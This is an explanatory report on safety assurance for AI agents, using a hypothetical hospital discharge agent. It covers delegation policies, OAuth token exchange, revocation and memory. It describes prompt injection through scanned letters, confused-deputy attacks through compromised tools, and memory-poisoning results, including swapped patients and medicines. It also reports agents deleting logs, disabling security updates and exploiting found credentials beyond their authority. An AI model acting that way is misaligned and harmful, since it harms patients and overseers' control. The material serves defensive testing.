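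Some of these problems are familiar to engineers, who have long tested control systems against delays and stale data and dealt with programs whose behaviour varies from run to run. Mirto and colleagues regard three things as specific to agents or considerably worse in them: nobody can list every acceptable run, plain-language tool descriptions act as contracts that can change without notice, and memory makes behaviour depend on history. A hospital that already assures infusion pumps may therefore have good methods for the environment problem but few for an agent's memory.

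### Which model results still count

The hospital can still use its earlier evidence. According to Mirto and colleagues, component tests remain valid for parts with stable outputs, such as a gateway that rejects malformed orders. Tests of the data format between two programs remain valid until either program changes. Engineers can still analyse the hazards of a particular tool call or handover, and feed the agent false replies to see how it responds. Controlling model and tool versions remains essential. None of these methods by itself shows that the parts work safely together.

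Suppose the discharge agent writes the summary it sends to the family doctor using the same drafting model, version and prompt that produced the 520 clean discharge summaries from the surgical ward. The test still supports the claim of fewer than 1 omission in 100 for the drafting itself, but not for the letters that leave the hospital, because the agent now selects which entries the drafting model receives. If the agent fails to fetch the allergy entry in 2% of cases, about 2% of the letters will lack the allergy even if the drafting is perfect. The doctor who used to sign each summary is no longer there to catch the omission.

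A model's bad test results carry over to an agent more readily than its good ones. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of their language models, including prompt injection. Khoo and colleagues cite research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they were built on. If the model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the hospital should expect the agent to do so until a test shows that the surrounding software prevents it. Even if the model resists such instructions, the agent might still obey them when they arrive in a tool's reply. Ghosh and colleagues call the risks that remain after testing a model in isolation "residual", and they call for testing the model again inside its workflow.

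### Whether to delegate, and how much

Arora and colleagues propose two documents for recording decisions about delegation. A team completes the Agency Justification Record before it chooses an architecture, to justify using an agent instead of something simpler. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- The team cannot reliably fix the number or order of the steps beforehand.
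- The work depends on free text or ambiguous information.
- It requires action across several systems.
- People can check progress before harm occurs.
- Approvals, reversible actions or other limits can contain the harm.
- The team has set a measurable improvement over the present method that would justify the added complexity.

Some conditions rule out an agent no matter how many criteria the task meets. They include a fixed workflow that already performs adequately, outcomes that nobody can verify, and irreversible or high-stakes actions. Arora and colleagues use the record to reject an agent for code review, because the steps are largely predictable and a prompted model would be enough. Their discharge system meets all six criteria.

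The discharge agent as built would not pass. It meets several of the conditions, since patients' needs vary, the notes are free text, the work spans several systems, and staff can see whether a visit has a date. But the agent orders blood thinners without approval, so the hospital has not contained the harm. Ordering them is also a high-stakes action, which should rule the agent out. Arora and colleagues' version passes because a clinician must sign off before anything becomes final. Their rule against high-stakes actions has to mean actions the agent can take without approval, since it would otherwise exclude their own example.

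Their example requires a 20% reduction in discharge delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. Fixing a figure in advance stops a team from declaring success afterwards on whatever happened to improve. But 90 episodes are too few to show whether medication errors have fallen. If one discharge in ten has an error now, a 20% improvement would reduce the number of errors in 90 discharges from about nine to about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need to include far more episodes or measure something more frequent, such as hours of delay.

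Once the team has justified an agent, it writes the Agentic Delegation Policy, which has six parts. The authority part sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. This short version for the discharge agent adapts Arora and colleagues' example and adds details to suit the hospital's agent:

| Part | Entry for the discharge agent |
|---|---|
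| Purpose | Prepare a discharge that a doctor has approved. Finish when medicines, transport and home care are in place and the nurse has a report. Stop after three failed attempts at a step, if needed data is missing for two hours, or if a clinician intervenes. |
| Authority: alone | Read this patient's record, compare medicine lists, and book transport that staff can cancel. |
| Authority: with approval | Order medicines, request home visits, and write to the family doctor. |
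| Authority: never | Sign a discharge order, change a standing medication order, open another patient's record, or alter its own permissions. |
| Information | Trust the current record over stored memories. Delete patient details when the episode of care ends. Keep only anonymised lessons about the process. |
| Coordination | Pass conflicting answers from other agents to a clinician. Let no other agent start work outside the request. |
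| Assurance | Log every record opened and every order. Test with instructions hidden in patient notes and with risky combinations of tools. |
| Evolution | Before a new model version goes live, repeat the tests of permissions and stopping rules, and obtain clinical sign-off. |

Control returns to staff at the stopping points in the purpose entry, and the policy should name the person who takes over. This could be the nurse who started the run, or the on-call clinician if the nurse has gone home. Suppose the community care agent fails to reply three times when transport is already due at 2 p.m. tomorrow and a medicine order is waiting for approval. Whoever takes over needs to know which actions are complete, which are pending and how long they have to cancel them. Otherwise a driver may arrive for a patient who has no care at home.

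A written prohibition works only if it is enforced. Arora and colleagues expect teams to implement the policy through prompts, tool definitions, policy software and monitors. For forbidden actions, a prompt is the weakest of these because a model can fail to follow it. Removing the permission from the agent's account is stronger, as long as the permission checks work. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent may need to read psychiatric notes and send letters, but it should not be able to copy the notes into the letters. Arora and colleagues would forbid conflicting combinations of tools and require a check before any later action that changes something.

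Two senior practitioners helped shape both documents. Arora and colleagues have so far tried them only on worked examples. The documents make omissions easier to see, but there is no evidence yet that teams who use them build safer agents.

### Starting from capabilities

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework includes Khoo and colleagues' proposal to match controls to the actions a system can take by itself. The framework divides each system into components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), design (how the agents connect, who has which access, and monitoring) and capabilities (the actions the system can take by itself). Khoo and colleagues emphasise capabilities most because tools are a poor basis for setting rules. Several search tools do much the same thing, while a single GitHub tool can both read proposed changes and commit code.

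Each entry in the framework's risk register must include a source among these elements, a failure mode and the resulting hazard. The failure may come from the agent itself, outside manipulation, or a faulty tool or resource. For example, the discharge agent might send a family doctor an outdated dose. The source would be the capability that the framework calls official communication, the failure mode would be agent failure, and the hazard would be harm to the patient. Each risk has controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt the most basic controls unchanged, should adopt or adapt the standard ones, and keep the rest for high-risk systems.

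The framework is better than the delegation policy at revealing what could go wrong, but worse at recording who decides. An assessor who works through the list of capabilities will notice that the agent sends official letters, even if the hospital thinks of the job as discharge planning. But the framework's elements don't include the people who approve actions, and a list of capabilities doesn't show who takes over at 6 p.m. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only those risks that research or industry cases support. That keeps the register short, but a hospital could omit a danger specific to its own wards because nobody has published on it. The discharge agent is risky enough to justify using both methods, with the capabilities found through the framework entered in the policy's authority section.

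### Actions that no listed part explains

Suppose the discharge agent completes 1,400 runs in a week and logs one medicine order for each, but the pharmacy's system holds 1,406 orders that trace back to the agent's requests. Staff find that the pharmacy agent orders a substitute by itself when a medicine is out of stock. The inventory listed the pharmacy agent only as receiving orders, so nothing in it explains the extra six. One of the substitutes might be a penicillin, ordered for an allergic patient because nobody rechecked the patient's allergies.

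The hospital found this fault by working back from effects in the outside world to a step in a run. The agent's log alone would have looked complete. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the system's monitoring boundary, which makes their actions hard to account for. Other signs of a badly drawn boundary are test results that change when every listed version has stayed the same, and an approval that no named person gave.

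Comparing two versions of an inventory would have missed the substitutes. Dutta and Moharir tested software for detecting what they call authority drift, in which an agent's powers change while its model and code stay the same. They made 33 changes to the declared powers of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval, and the software detected and correctly classified all of them. However, they made all the changes in the inventory files, and they acknowledge that the method depends on people declaring the agent's powers accurately.

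An inventory can also omit components or entire agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that looks for agents on company computers by reading configuration files in each user's profile. The detector misses tool servers set up inside a particular project folder. TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about, though the figure calls for some caution because a vendor, Token Security, commissioned the survey. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the official register with the agents that are actually running and denying access to any unregistered ones.

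That comparison would not have caught the pharmacy agent, because the agent was already on the register. The hospital must either list the agent's power to substitute medicines, along with an allergy check and evidence that the check works, or have the agent's operator switch that power off.

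## Checking whose authority an agent acts under

The pharmacy agent could order substitutes only because someone had given its account that power. An agent's permissions determine how much harm a mistake does as much as its model does. If the static drafting model writes "order seven days of the blood thinner" in a summary, nothing happens until a doctor reads it. If the discharge agent sends the same instruction to the pharmacy through a read-only account, the pharmacy's system rejects it. If the account can order medicines, the tablets are delivered to the ward.

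A static model therefore needs no identity of its own. The hospital controls who may use it, and the doctor who signs the summary answers for the result. An agent, however, sends requests to other systems, and each has to decide whether to carry them out.

Checking an agent's authority begins with authentication, which establishes who is making the request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, points out that an agent acting for someone has to pass two such checks. One confirms that the software is the agent it appears to be, and the other confirms that a real user signed in and meant to delegate the task. Authorisation then determines whether this agent may take this action for this user now. Accountability is the ability to show afterwards who acted, who gave permission and whether the permission was still valid.

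A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose the discharge agent presents the correct key and opens the record of a patient on another ward. Authentication has worked, but authorisation has failed because the service account can open that record and the nurse who started the run cannot. If the log shows only the service account, accountability has failed too.

Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguish what a system can do from what it has the right to do. People usually know that being able to open a file doesn't mean they are allowed to. Software needs explicit controls to enforce the distinction, and without them it will act to the limit of its abilities, which for the discharge agent is 4,000 records.

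### Impersonation and delegation

The hospital could set up the agent's access to patient records in several ways, and each leaves a different entry in the log.

| Arrangement | Name in the records log | What an investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Discharge agent | Which software acted, but not for whom |
| Impersonation | Nurse | Whose authority it used, but not that software acted |
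| Delegation | Nurse and discharge agent | Whose authority it used and which software acted |

Impersonation is common because people can easily give an agent their password or run it on their own computer under their own login. South adds the example of agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. If the transport company offers only a website and the agent books through the nurse's account, the company can hardly tell the agent from the nurse. If the nurse later denies having cancelled an ambulance, nobody can prove that the nurse did it.

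Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets software use an account without the owner's password. An authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that lets its holder take certain actions for a limited time. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, define how software can trade one token for another. In the hospital the exchange would go like this:

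1. The nurse signs in, and the server issues a token whose subject field, `sub`, names the nurse.
2. The agent obtains a separate token that proves its own identity.
3. The agent sends both to the server, the nurse's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and asks for read access to the records service.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this nurse. The nurse's token can carry a field, `may_act`, that names a permitted actor.
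5. The server issues a new token for the records service. Its `sub` field names the nurse, its `act` field names the agent, and other fields give the permitted actions and the expiry time.
6. The records service checks the new token, carries out the request and logs both names.

The same standard also supports impersonation. If the agent sends only the nurse's token, the server can return a new one with no `act` field, and the request will appear to the records service to come from the nurse. A supplier's assurance that its product "uses token exchange" therefore doesn't establish whether the token identifies the agent as well as the user. The assessor should check a real token and then the log of the service that received it, since a service may receive both names and record only one.

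The chain of delegation can also break at the tool server. South noted in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol governed authorisation between the agent's software and the tool server, but not how the tool server logged in to the system behind it. Suppliers often wrote that part themselves. The discharge agent could present a valid delegated token to a tool server that then opens patient records with one shared key, and the records log would again show neither the nurse nor the agent.

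### Narrowing authority at each step

When the discharge agent asks the transport agent to book a car, it passes on some of the authority it received from the nurse. The rule for doing this safely is attenuation: each step may pass on the same authority or less, never more. If *A*₀ is the set of things the nurse may do, and *A*ₖ is the set that the *k*th delegate may do for the nurse, then

*A*ₖ ⊆ *A*ₖ₋₁ for every step *k*

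The nurse may read and update 12 records. The discharge agent might receive permission to read one of them, and the transport agent might receive permission to see only that patient's address and whether the patient can manage stairs. If the transport agent requests the diagnosis, the records service should reject the request because the agent's permission doesn't cover it.

Forbidding all delegation by agents tends to make a system less safe. Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, that it leads people to share credentials. An agent that cannot give the transport agent a narrow permission may hand over its own key instead.

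Attenuation limits what passes down the chain, but an agent also has permissions of its own. The safe rule for the discharge agent is that its effective authority *E* covers only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is what the nurse may do, *G* is what the hospital allows the agent to do for anyone, and *T* is what this task requires. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a scanned letter, and the agent follows it and sends out every record it can open. With the service account's authority, the agent exposes 4,000 records. If the records service permits only what both the nurse and the agent may open, the agent exposes 12. Limiting the run to the patient going home would reduce that to one, but the records service would then need information about which task the agent is working on. Most hospitals already record which staff may open which files,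 so cutting the exposure by 99.7%, from 4,000 records to 12, is usually easier than cutting it from 12 to one.

Under this rule, if the nurse has no right to prescribe, an agent acting for the nurse has none either, whatever its account can do. The authority for the blood thinner has to come from a doctor. Approval by a clinician therefore provides a permission that the run would otherwise lack, as well as a chance to catch mistakes.

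Applied literally, the rule would also block some legitimate work. For example, the pharmacy agent has to check stock levels, which the nurse may have no right to see. Bucci and colleagues let a delegate combine the authority it receives with permissions it holds independently, as long as it never passes on authority it doesn't have. The hospital can allow this for a short list of functions, such as answering "in stock" or "out of stock" without showing the nurse the stock database. Someone might use any function on the list to get the agent to use its own authority on their behalf, so each function needs a separate test.

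Even when risky combinations of tools are forbidden, an agent can still combine permissions granted by different people. One nurse might let the agent read a list of patients by bed number, and another might let it read test results that carry bed numbers but no names. Each permission is narrow, but together they reveal which patient has which result. Checking every step for attenuation would not detect this, because no step widened the agent's permissions. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result, but they leave both questions open.

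South describes a related problem with shared agents. A chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a group chat, and the agent discloses salaries because the officer is allowed to see them. The safe rule would limit answers to what everyone in the chat is allowed to see, but South found no popular protocol that supports this. The same problem arises with psychiatric notes if a doctor's agent answers questions in a ward's group chat that includes porters and agency staff.

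When agents delegate in a long chain, designers also have to choose how to narrow the token at each step. In a token-exchange system, the agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates, which adds a delay but keeps control in one place. Newer token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. This is faster and works between organisations, but makes the tokens harder to cancel. RFC 8693 can record a chain by nesting one `act` field inside another, but it tells services to base their decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. A token that lists every agent in the chain is therefore evidence of who took part, but not that each step narrowed the authority.

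### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy" in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, using a permission the user did not have.

The six cyber agencies apply the idea to a procurement agent in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have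 approved directly. This triggers no alerts, because every log entry shows a trusted agent using its normal permissions.

In the hospital, an attacker could compromise the bus timetable tool to reach the 4,000 records. This could happen because the service receiving a request checks only the deputy's permissions. If the service had also checked the permissions of whoever the deputy was working for, Hardy's compiler could not have written to the billing file. This check is less effective for an agent that reads documents. The writer of a scanned letter has no authority, but the agent reads the letter during a run that the nurse started, so any request the letter prompts still carries the nurse's authority. Checking both sets of permissions limits the loss to the records of the nurse's 12 patients but does not prevent it. To prevent it, the agent must keep instructions separate from data, which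 depends on the model and the software around it.

Bucci and colleagues call this version "Confused deputy 2.0", in which a crafted input redirects the agent without breaking any access rule. They add that agents have gone beyond their authority by finding and exploiting weaknesses in the systems around them. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions might find and use a forgotten credential. A list of the permissions the hospital granted is therefore incomplete evidence of what the agent can do. The assessor also needs to know which passwords and keys the agent could find in the files, logs and settings it can read.

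### Stolen credentials

An attacker who has an agent's credentials can use its access without misleading the agent. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Those companies had given Drift standing access to their customer records, and the tokens worked for anyone who presented them, a danger that testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed.

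NIST explains why such thefts succeed. An ordinary token is a "bearer" token, which gives access to anyone who holds it. A static API key, a long password that one program uses to call another, is usually worse because it opens the whole service and may never expire. People leave both kinds of credential in configuration files and logs. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key tied to the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

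Bucci and colleagues describe a subtler case from a real deployment. They don't name the deployment or say how much damage the attack did. The system signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The designers fixed the fault by putting one signature over both. The discharge agent would have a similar fault if a doctor's approval said only "approved", because someone could attach it to another order. The approval should be in the same signed record as the patient, drug, dose and quantity.

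### Stopping an agent that has already started

Suppose the hospital withdraws the agent's permission just after the server has issued a 60-minute token. If the services check only the token's expiry time, the token will work for the rest of the hour. At 20 actions a minute, the agent can take up to 1,200 actions after revocation, compared with 1,400 on a normal day (200 runs of seven steps each).

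A five-minute token would reduce the maximum to 100 actions. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. A token good for 50 operations allows at most 50 more, however fast the agent works. Neither limit helps if the agent can renew its token without a new check of whether it should still have one.

A stricter approach is to check every request with a central policy service, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. It gives the example of a customer-support agent that instead relies on permission decisions saved at start-up. After an attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, the agent still reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. Checking every request still leaves a small gap because, as Bucci and Lu note, someone may revoke a permission just as the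 agent uses it. The hospital must therefore decide beforehand whether an action already in progress may finish.

A system that relies on central checks also needs a rule for when the policy service is down. Bucci and Lu would refuse any action that the system cannot verify. Bucci and colleagues also refuse by default, but they allow exceptions that have been designed and justified, such as emergency access. Refusal suits the discharge agent, because a nurse can ring the transport company instead, but it would not suit a system that opens the drug cupboard during a cardiac arrest.

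Revoking access is hardest across a chain of agents. South calls this problem largely unsolved, particularly for tokens that agents have narrowed without contacting the server. If the hospital cuts off the discharge agent, the transport agent may still hold a token that works. The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID Foundation standard, lets one system notify others within moments that access has ended, but only systems that have adopted it will act on the notice. South also distinguishes cancelling an agent's current tokens from removing its account everywhere. A compromised agent can become active again if its account still exists.

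### When the user has left

The nurse might start a discharge at 5.50 p.m. and go home at 6. At 7 the patient's temperature rises and a doctor cancels the discharge, but nobody cancels the agent's run. The agent still has a valid token and permission to book transport, so a driver arrives in the morning to collect a patient who is no longer being discharged. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution", where valid credentials continue to authorise actions after the purpose has ended. No attacker is involved, and every permission check returns the correct result.

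An editor's draft proposes that services also consider "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind the delegation can still authorise, redirect, revoke or validate the action. A person who has left the building, resigned or lost consciousness may be unable to do so. Current authorisation standards have no such signal. The proposal has not been implemented or trialled, and this state would be hard to measure in general because a person can be partly available, such as a nurse at home with a phone. A cruder version is enough for a hospital, which can also apply the handover in its delegation policy to every open run at the end of a shift, and can stop a run when the discharge order changes.

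An agent on a long task may need to authenticate when nobody is signed in. South's example is an agent that spends weeks preparing for a new employee by ordering equipment and setting up accounts, and has to authenticate after the manager has logged off. A permanent identity for the agent would allow this, but it is also a better target for thieves, and South argues that the organisation must then be able to remove it quickly from every system. For exceptional decisions, a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication can send a request to the right person's phone while the agent carries on with other work.

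### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its job requires. In the cyber agencies' example of an agent that installs software updates, a user outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. Least privilege would have prevented much of the harm, since an update agent doesn't need to delete logs and the organisation could remove that permission without affecting its work.

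The same agencies describe an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts, because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. Removing the permission is harder here, because managing updates may be part of the agent's job. If the discharge agent is told to free beds before noon, it might similarly book every patient's transport for 9 a.m., including those whose medicines arrive at 11. The agent and the nurse are both allowed to book transport, and the task requires it. The action is therefore in every set in the formula, so it is also in their intersection and is permitted.

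Bucci and Lu observe that a credential can state what a system may do without capturing the purpose or conditions of the original grant. The hospital can restore some of that meaning with rules about order and timing, such as refusing any booking before the medicines are ready, and with limits on quantity, so that one run cannot book five cars. These rules cover only the mistakes that someone has anticipated. The underlying difficulty, which Booth and colleagues pose as an open question, is how an organisation should set least privilege when it cannot fully predict which actions the agent will need. If the grant is too broad, it permits unwanted actions, and if it is too narrow, the agent constantly has to stop or ask for help.

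Requests for approval take up clinicians' time. The hospital's delegation policy requires approval for medicine orders, home visits and letters to family doctors, which could mean 600 approvals a day across 200 runs. If clinicians give each one 30 seconds of proper attention, they will spend five hours a day on approvals. At five seconds each, the work would take only 50 minutes, but the hospital would be recording 600 human decisions that nobody had properly considered.

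NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "allow". Users can fall into the same habit when an agent asks for approval too often, even if no attacker is involved. South gives the example of a marketing analyst whose single instruction leads an agent to make hundreds of changes to advertising budgets within seconds, too many to approve individually.

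The usual remedy is to approve limits in advance and ask only about exceptions. The hospital could let the agent order a repeat of a medicine that a doctor has already prescribed at the same dose, and send only changes and new drugs for approval. If these make up a tenth of the medicine orders, approvals fall from 200 a day to 20. The software must apply the rule correctly, because a new drug misclassified as a repeat will reach the patient without anyone having checked it. The Australian Signals Directorate sensibly adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when human approval is required.

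South also discusses letting a user approve a plain instruction, such as booking travel for a conference, and having AI translate it into precise permissions that software would strictly enforce. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but a translation error gives the agent the wrong permissions. If the user sees only the instruction and not the resulting permissions, their approval is weak evidence that they agreed to those permissions.

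### What the standards cover

Many of the parts needed for this check already exist. South considers current OAuth methods adequate for a single organisation whose agents work while the user is signed in. The discharge agent falls outside that case because it works with agents that other organisations operate, some of its runs outlast a shift, and several people may depend on the same run.

| Question | Available now | Still open |
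|---|---|---|
| Is this the right agent? | SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs short-lived identities that other systems can verify | Recognising agents from organisations that share no infrastructure |
| Whose authority is it using? | Token exchange, with user and agent in one token | A common way to show this across different kinds of token |
| May it take this action? | Finely scoped tokens and a separate policy service | Permissions for steps that nobody can predict |
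| Can someone stop it everywhere? | Short-lived tokens and Shared Signals | Tokens narrowed without the server |
| Does the purpose still hold? | Requests for approval by phone | A standard signal that the task has ended or the user cannot intervene |

The gap in the second row is narrower than the others, and work on it is under way. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft for the internet's main standards body, says the `act` field exists but nobody has defined a consistent way to use it across the main token types, so one service may fail to recognise the agent named in another's token. The draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, so a supplier who cites it should say which version they follow and what has replaced it. The earlier *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a separate delegation token that ties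 the user's identity to the agent's.

NIST's work is at an early stage too. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask for comments on a possible demonstration project and name OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards that it might use. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable way to begin, but NIST's first results may be of little help with the community care agent if an outside company runs it. According to the August post, which draws on the comments, organisations are repeating old mistakes with agents, including shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October and covers the design of the identity systems.

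Large organisations are not far ahead of these documents. In its March 2026 answer to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that agents expect from identity systems and the systems that organisations have installed. In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the federal government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A hospital that cannot yet meet every requirement is not unusual, but it has to make a narrower safety claim. For example, it might claim to control its own records, but not what the outside care provider's agent does with an address.

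### Evidence to ask for

Permission checks are ordinary software with fixed rules, so an assessor can demand much stronger evidence about them than about the model. For example, a script can check the claim that an agent acting for this nurse can open only the records of the nurse's 12 patients. In a copy of the records system, the script can present the delegated token and request each of the other 3,988 records that the service account could open, so nobody has to estimate a failure rate from a sample. The records service should refuse every request. The test should exclude the model, because a refusal by the model shows only that it declined on that occasion.

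The assessor of the discharge agent should ask for the following as well:

- **Traces from the receiving end.** Pick 50 actions from the logs of the records service, pharmacy and transport company. For each, the hospital should be able to name the user, agent, run and grant behind it. Starting from the agent's own log would miss actions like the pharmacy agent's substitutes. These traces identify patients and staff, so the hospital also needs to control who can read them.
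- **A list of credentials.** It should give the age, expiry, storage place and permissions of each key and token, and cover those that the agent could find as well as those issued to it. A permanent key in a configuration file is a finding even if nobody has misused it.
- **A revocation drill.** Withdraw the agent's permission in the middle of a run, at its highest working speed, and count the actions that every service and downstream agent still accepts. If the hospital says tokens last five minutes and the test finds 900 late actions at 20 a minute, some part of the system is using an older token or a saved decision.
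- **An attempt to widen authority.** Have the transport agent present its token and request the diagnosis, and have it try to pass on a permission it never received. Both attempts should fail at the service that holds the data.
- **A confused-deputy test.** Put an instruction in a scanned letter that asks for another patient's record. Record separately whether the model followed the instruction and whether the records service refused the request. A pass that depends only on the model is much weaker.
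- **An abandoned run.** Start a discharge, sign the nurse out and cancel the discharge order. The run should stop or pass to a named person before it takes another action that affects the patient.
- **Approvals under normal workload.** Compare the time clinicians spend on each approval with the time needed to read it. Then add 40 orders with known errors to a week's approvals, with a block that keeps them from reaching the pharmacy. If clinicians reject 30, the approval step misses about a quarter of such errors, and the safety case cannot treat it as a reliable barrier.

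The hospital should repeat the record test for more than one nurse, including someone who has just changed wards. If that nurse's account can still open last month's 12 records as well as this month's 12, the agent will pass every test and yet have access to all 24.

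## Checking what an agent remembers

Old notes can affect an agent's current run, just as old permissions can. The discharge agent ends most runs by storing something it has learned, such as that the ward's transport is easier to book before noon, and it reads some of these notes in later runs. Unlike the static drafting model, it therefore doesn't start every run in the same condition.

### What lasts beyond a run

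*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's memory separately from the systems it uses to look up documents. An assessor needs to divide memory more finely than into single-task and persistent, because different people control different kinds of memory and each kind takes different work to correct.

| Kind | Example in the hospital | Does it outlast the run? | How to correct it |
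|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one run | The patient's record and the replies so far | No, unless the agent copies it elsewhere | Stop the run and start again |
| Stored notes | "Book transport before noon" | Yes | Change the note and anything the agent wrote from it |
| Retrieved documents | The ward's discharge guideline | Yes, but staff maintain it | Issue a new version |
| Learned procedures | A saved sequence of steps for booking a stretcher | Yes | Withdraw the procedure and retest |
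| Changed weights | None, unless the supplier trains on the hospital's runs | Yes, in every later run | Retrain, or go back to an older model |

Even within a single run, information can remain in the context after the message that supplied it is gone. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave a model only the five most recent messages of a conversation. By the eighth message, the model could no longer see the user's first message, which named their city. But it could still see an earlier reply that had drawn on that message, and the eighth message still reflected where the user lived.

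### Why one run affects the next

A simple rule describes an agent with persistent memory:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is the memory at the start of run *t*, *o*ₜ is everything the agent observes during that run, including the results of its own actions, and *f* is the process that determines what to store. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses a wider version in which the model, tools and workflow can also change.

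The drafting model has no *m*, so the hospital could treat its 520 test drafts as independent when it calculated a bound on the omission rate. But the agent's 500th run depends on what it observed in the previous 499. A false observation in run 3 can cause the same mistake in dozens of later runs, so failures cluster and the calculation is not valid for a sequence of live runs.

A tester can make the trials independent again by emptying the agent's memory before each one. The result is sound, but it applies at most to the agent's first day, because by that evening the agent has completed 200 runs and may hold 200 notes.

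Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that a harmful note enters the store and stays there. After 90 days, the chance that the store holds at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Trials that start from an empty memory would not find such a note, however many were run. Running 520 trials on one copy of the 90-day memory tests only once whether a harmful note gets in, because all 520 share the same notes.

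### Honest entries that are wrong

Many wrong entries were correct when the agent stored them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory wrong without directly contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both remarks in a long history of unrelated conversation, then gave the model three queries. The first asked whether the old fact still held, the second took the old fact for granted, and the third was an ordinary request whose right answer depended on the new fact.

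Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested without added memory software, scoring 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Newer models may do better. The differences between types of query matter more to a tester. In the simpler scenarios, Gemini recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly, but only 30% when the request assumed the old fact was still true. A nurse is more likely to tell the agent to arrange for a patient's daughter to collect the tablets than to ask whether the daughter still lives nearby.

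Memory software did not solve this. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems that Chao and colleagues tried, usually found the new information when it needed it but seldom retired the old entry. When LightMem looked up entries that new evidence had made outdated, it flagged only 3.3% of them for an update. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that identifies which older memories are invalidated by new information as it is stored. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests, which are most of what a hospital agent receives, the prototype still scored only 32% in the simpler scenarios and 43% in the harder ones.

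### Entries that an outsider plants

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attempts to plant false memories succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, and that defences against prompt injection only partly addressed the problem. One difficulty is that the harmful text arrives in one run and takes effect in another, where the user's request is innocent.

An attacker may not need direct access to the memory store to corrupt an agent's memory. An ordinary user can carry out MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), through ordinary queries, provided that all users share one memory. One of the agents tested was a health-record agent built on GPT-4, with two sets of real hospital data. The aim was to make it answer a question about one patient with another's data, or substitute one medicine for another.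 The attack succeeded in 57% of test queries when swapping patients and 90% when swapping medicines. The agent's accuracy on other queries hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only average accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a similar agent with GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty and 6.67% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient concerned. Testing with an empty memory therefore exaggerated this risk, though it hides others. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be difficult against the millions of records in a real hospital. That is plausible for a patient with many records in the agent's memory, but a newly admitted patient may have none. The result also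 comes from a single pair of patients, and the success rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories at a time instead of three.

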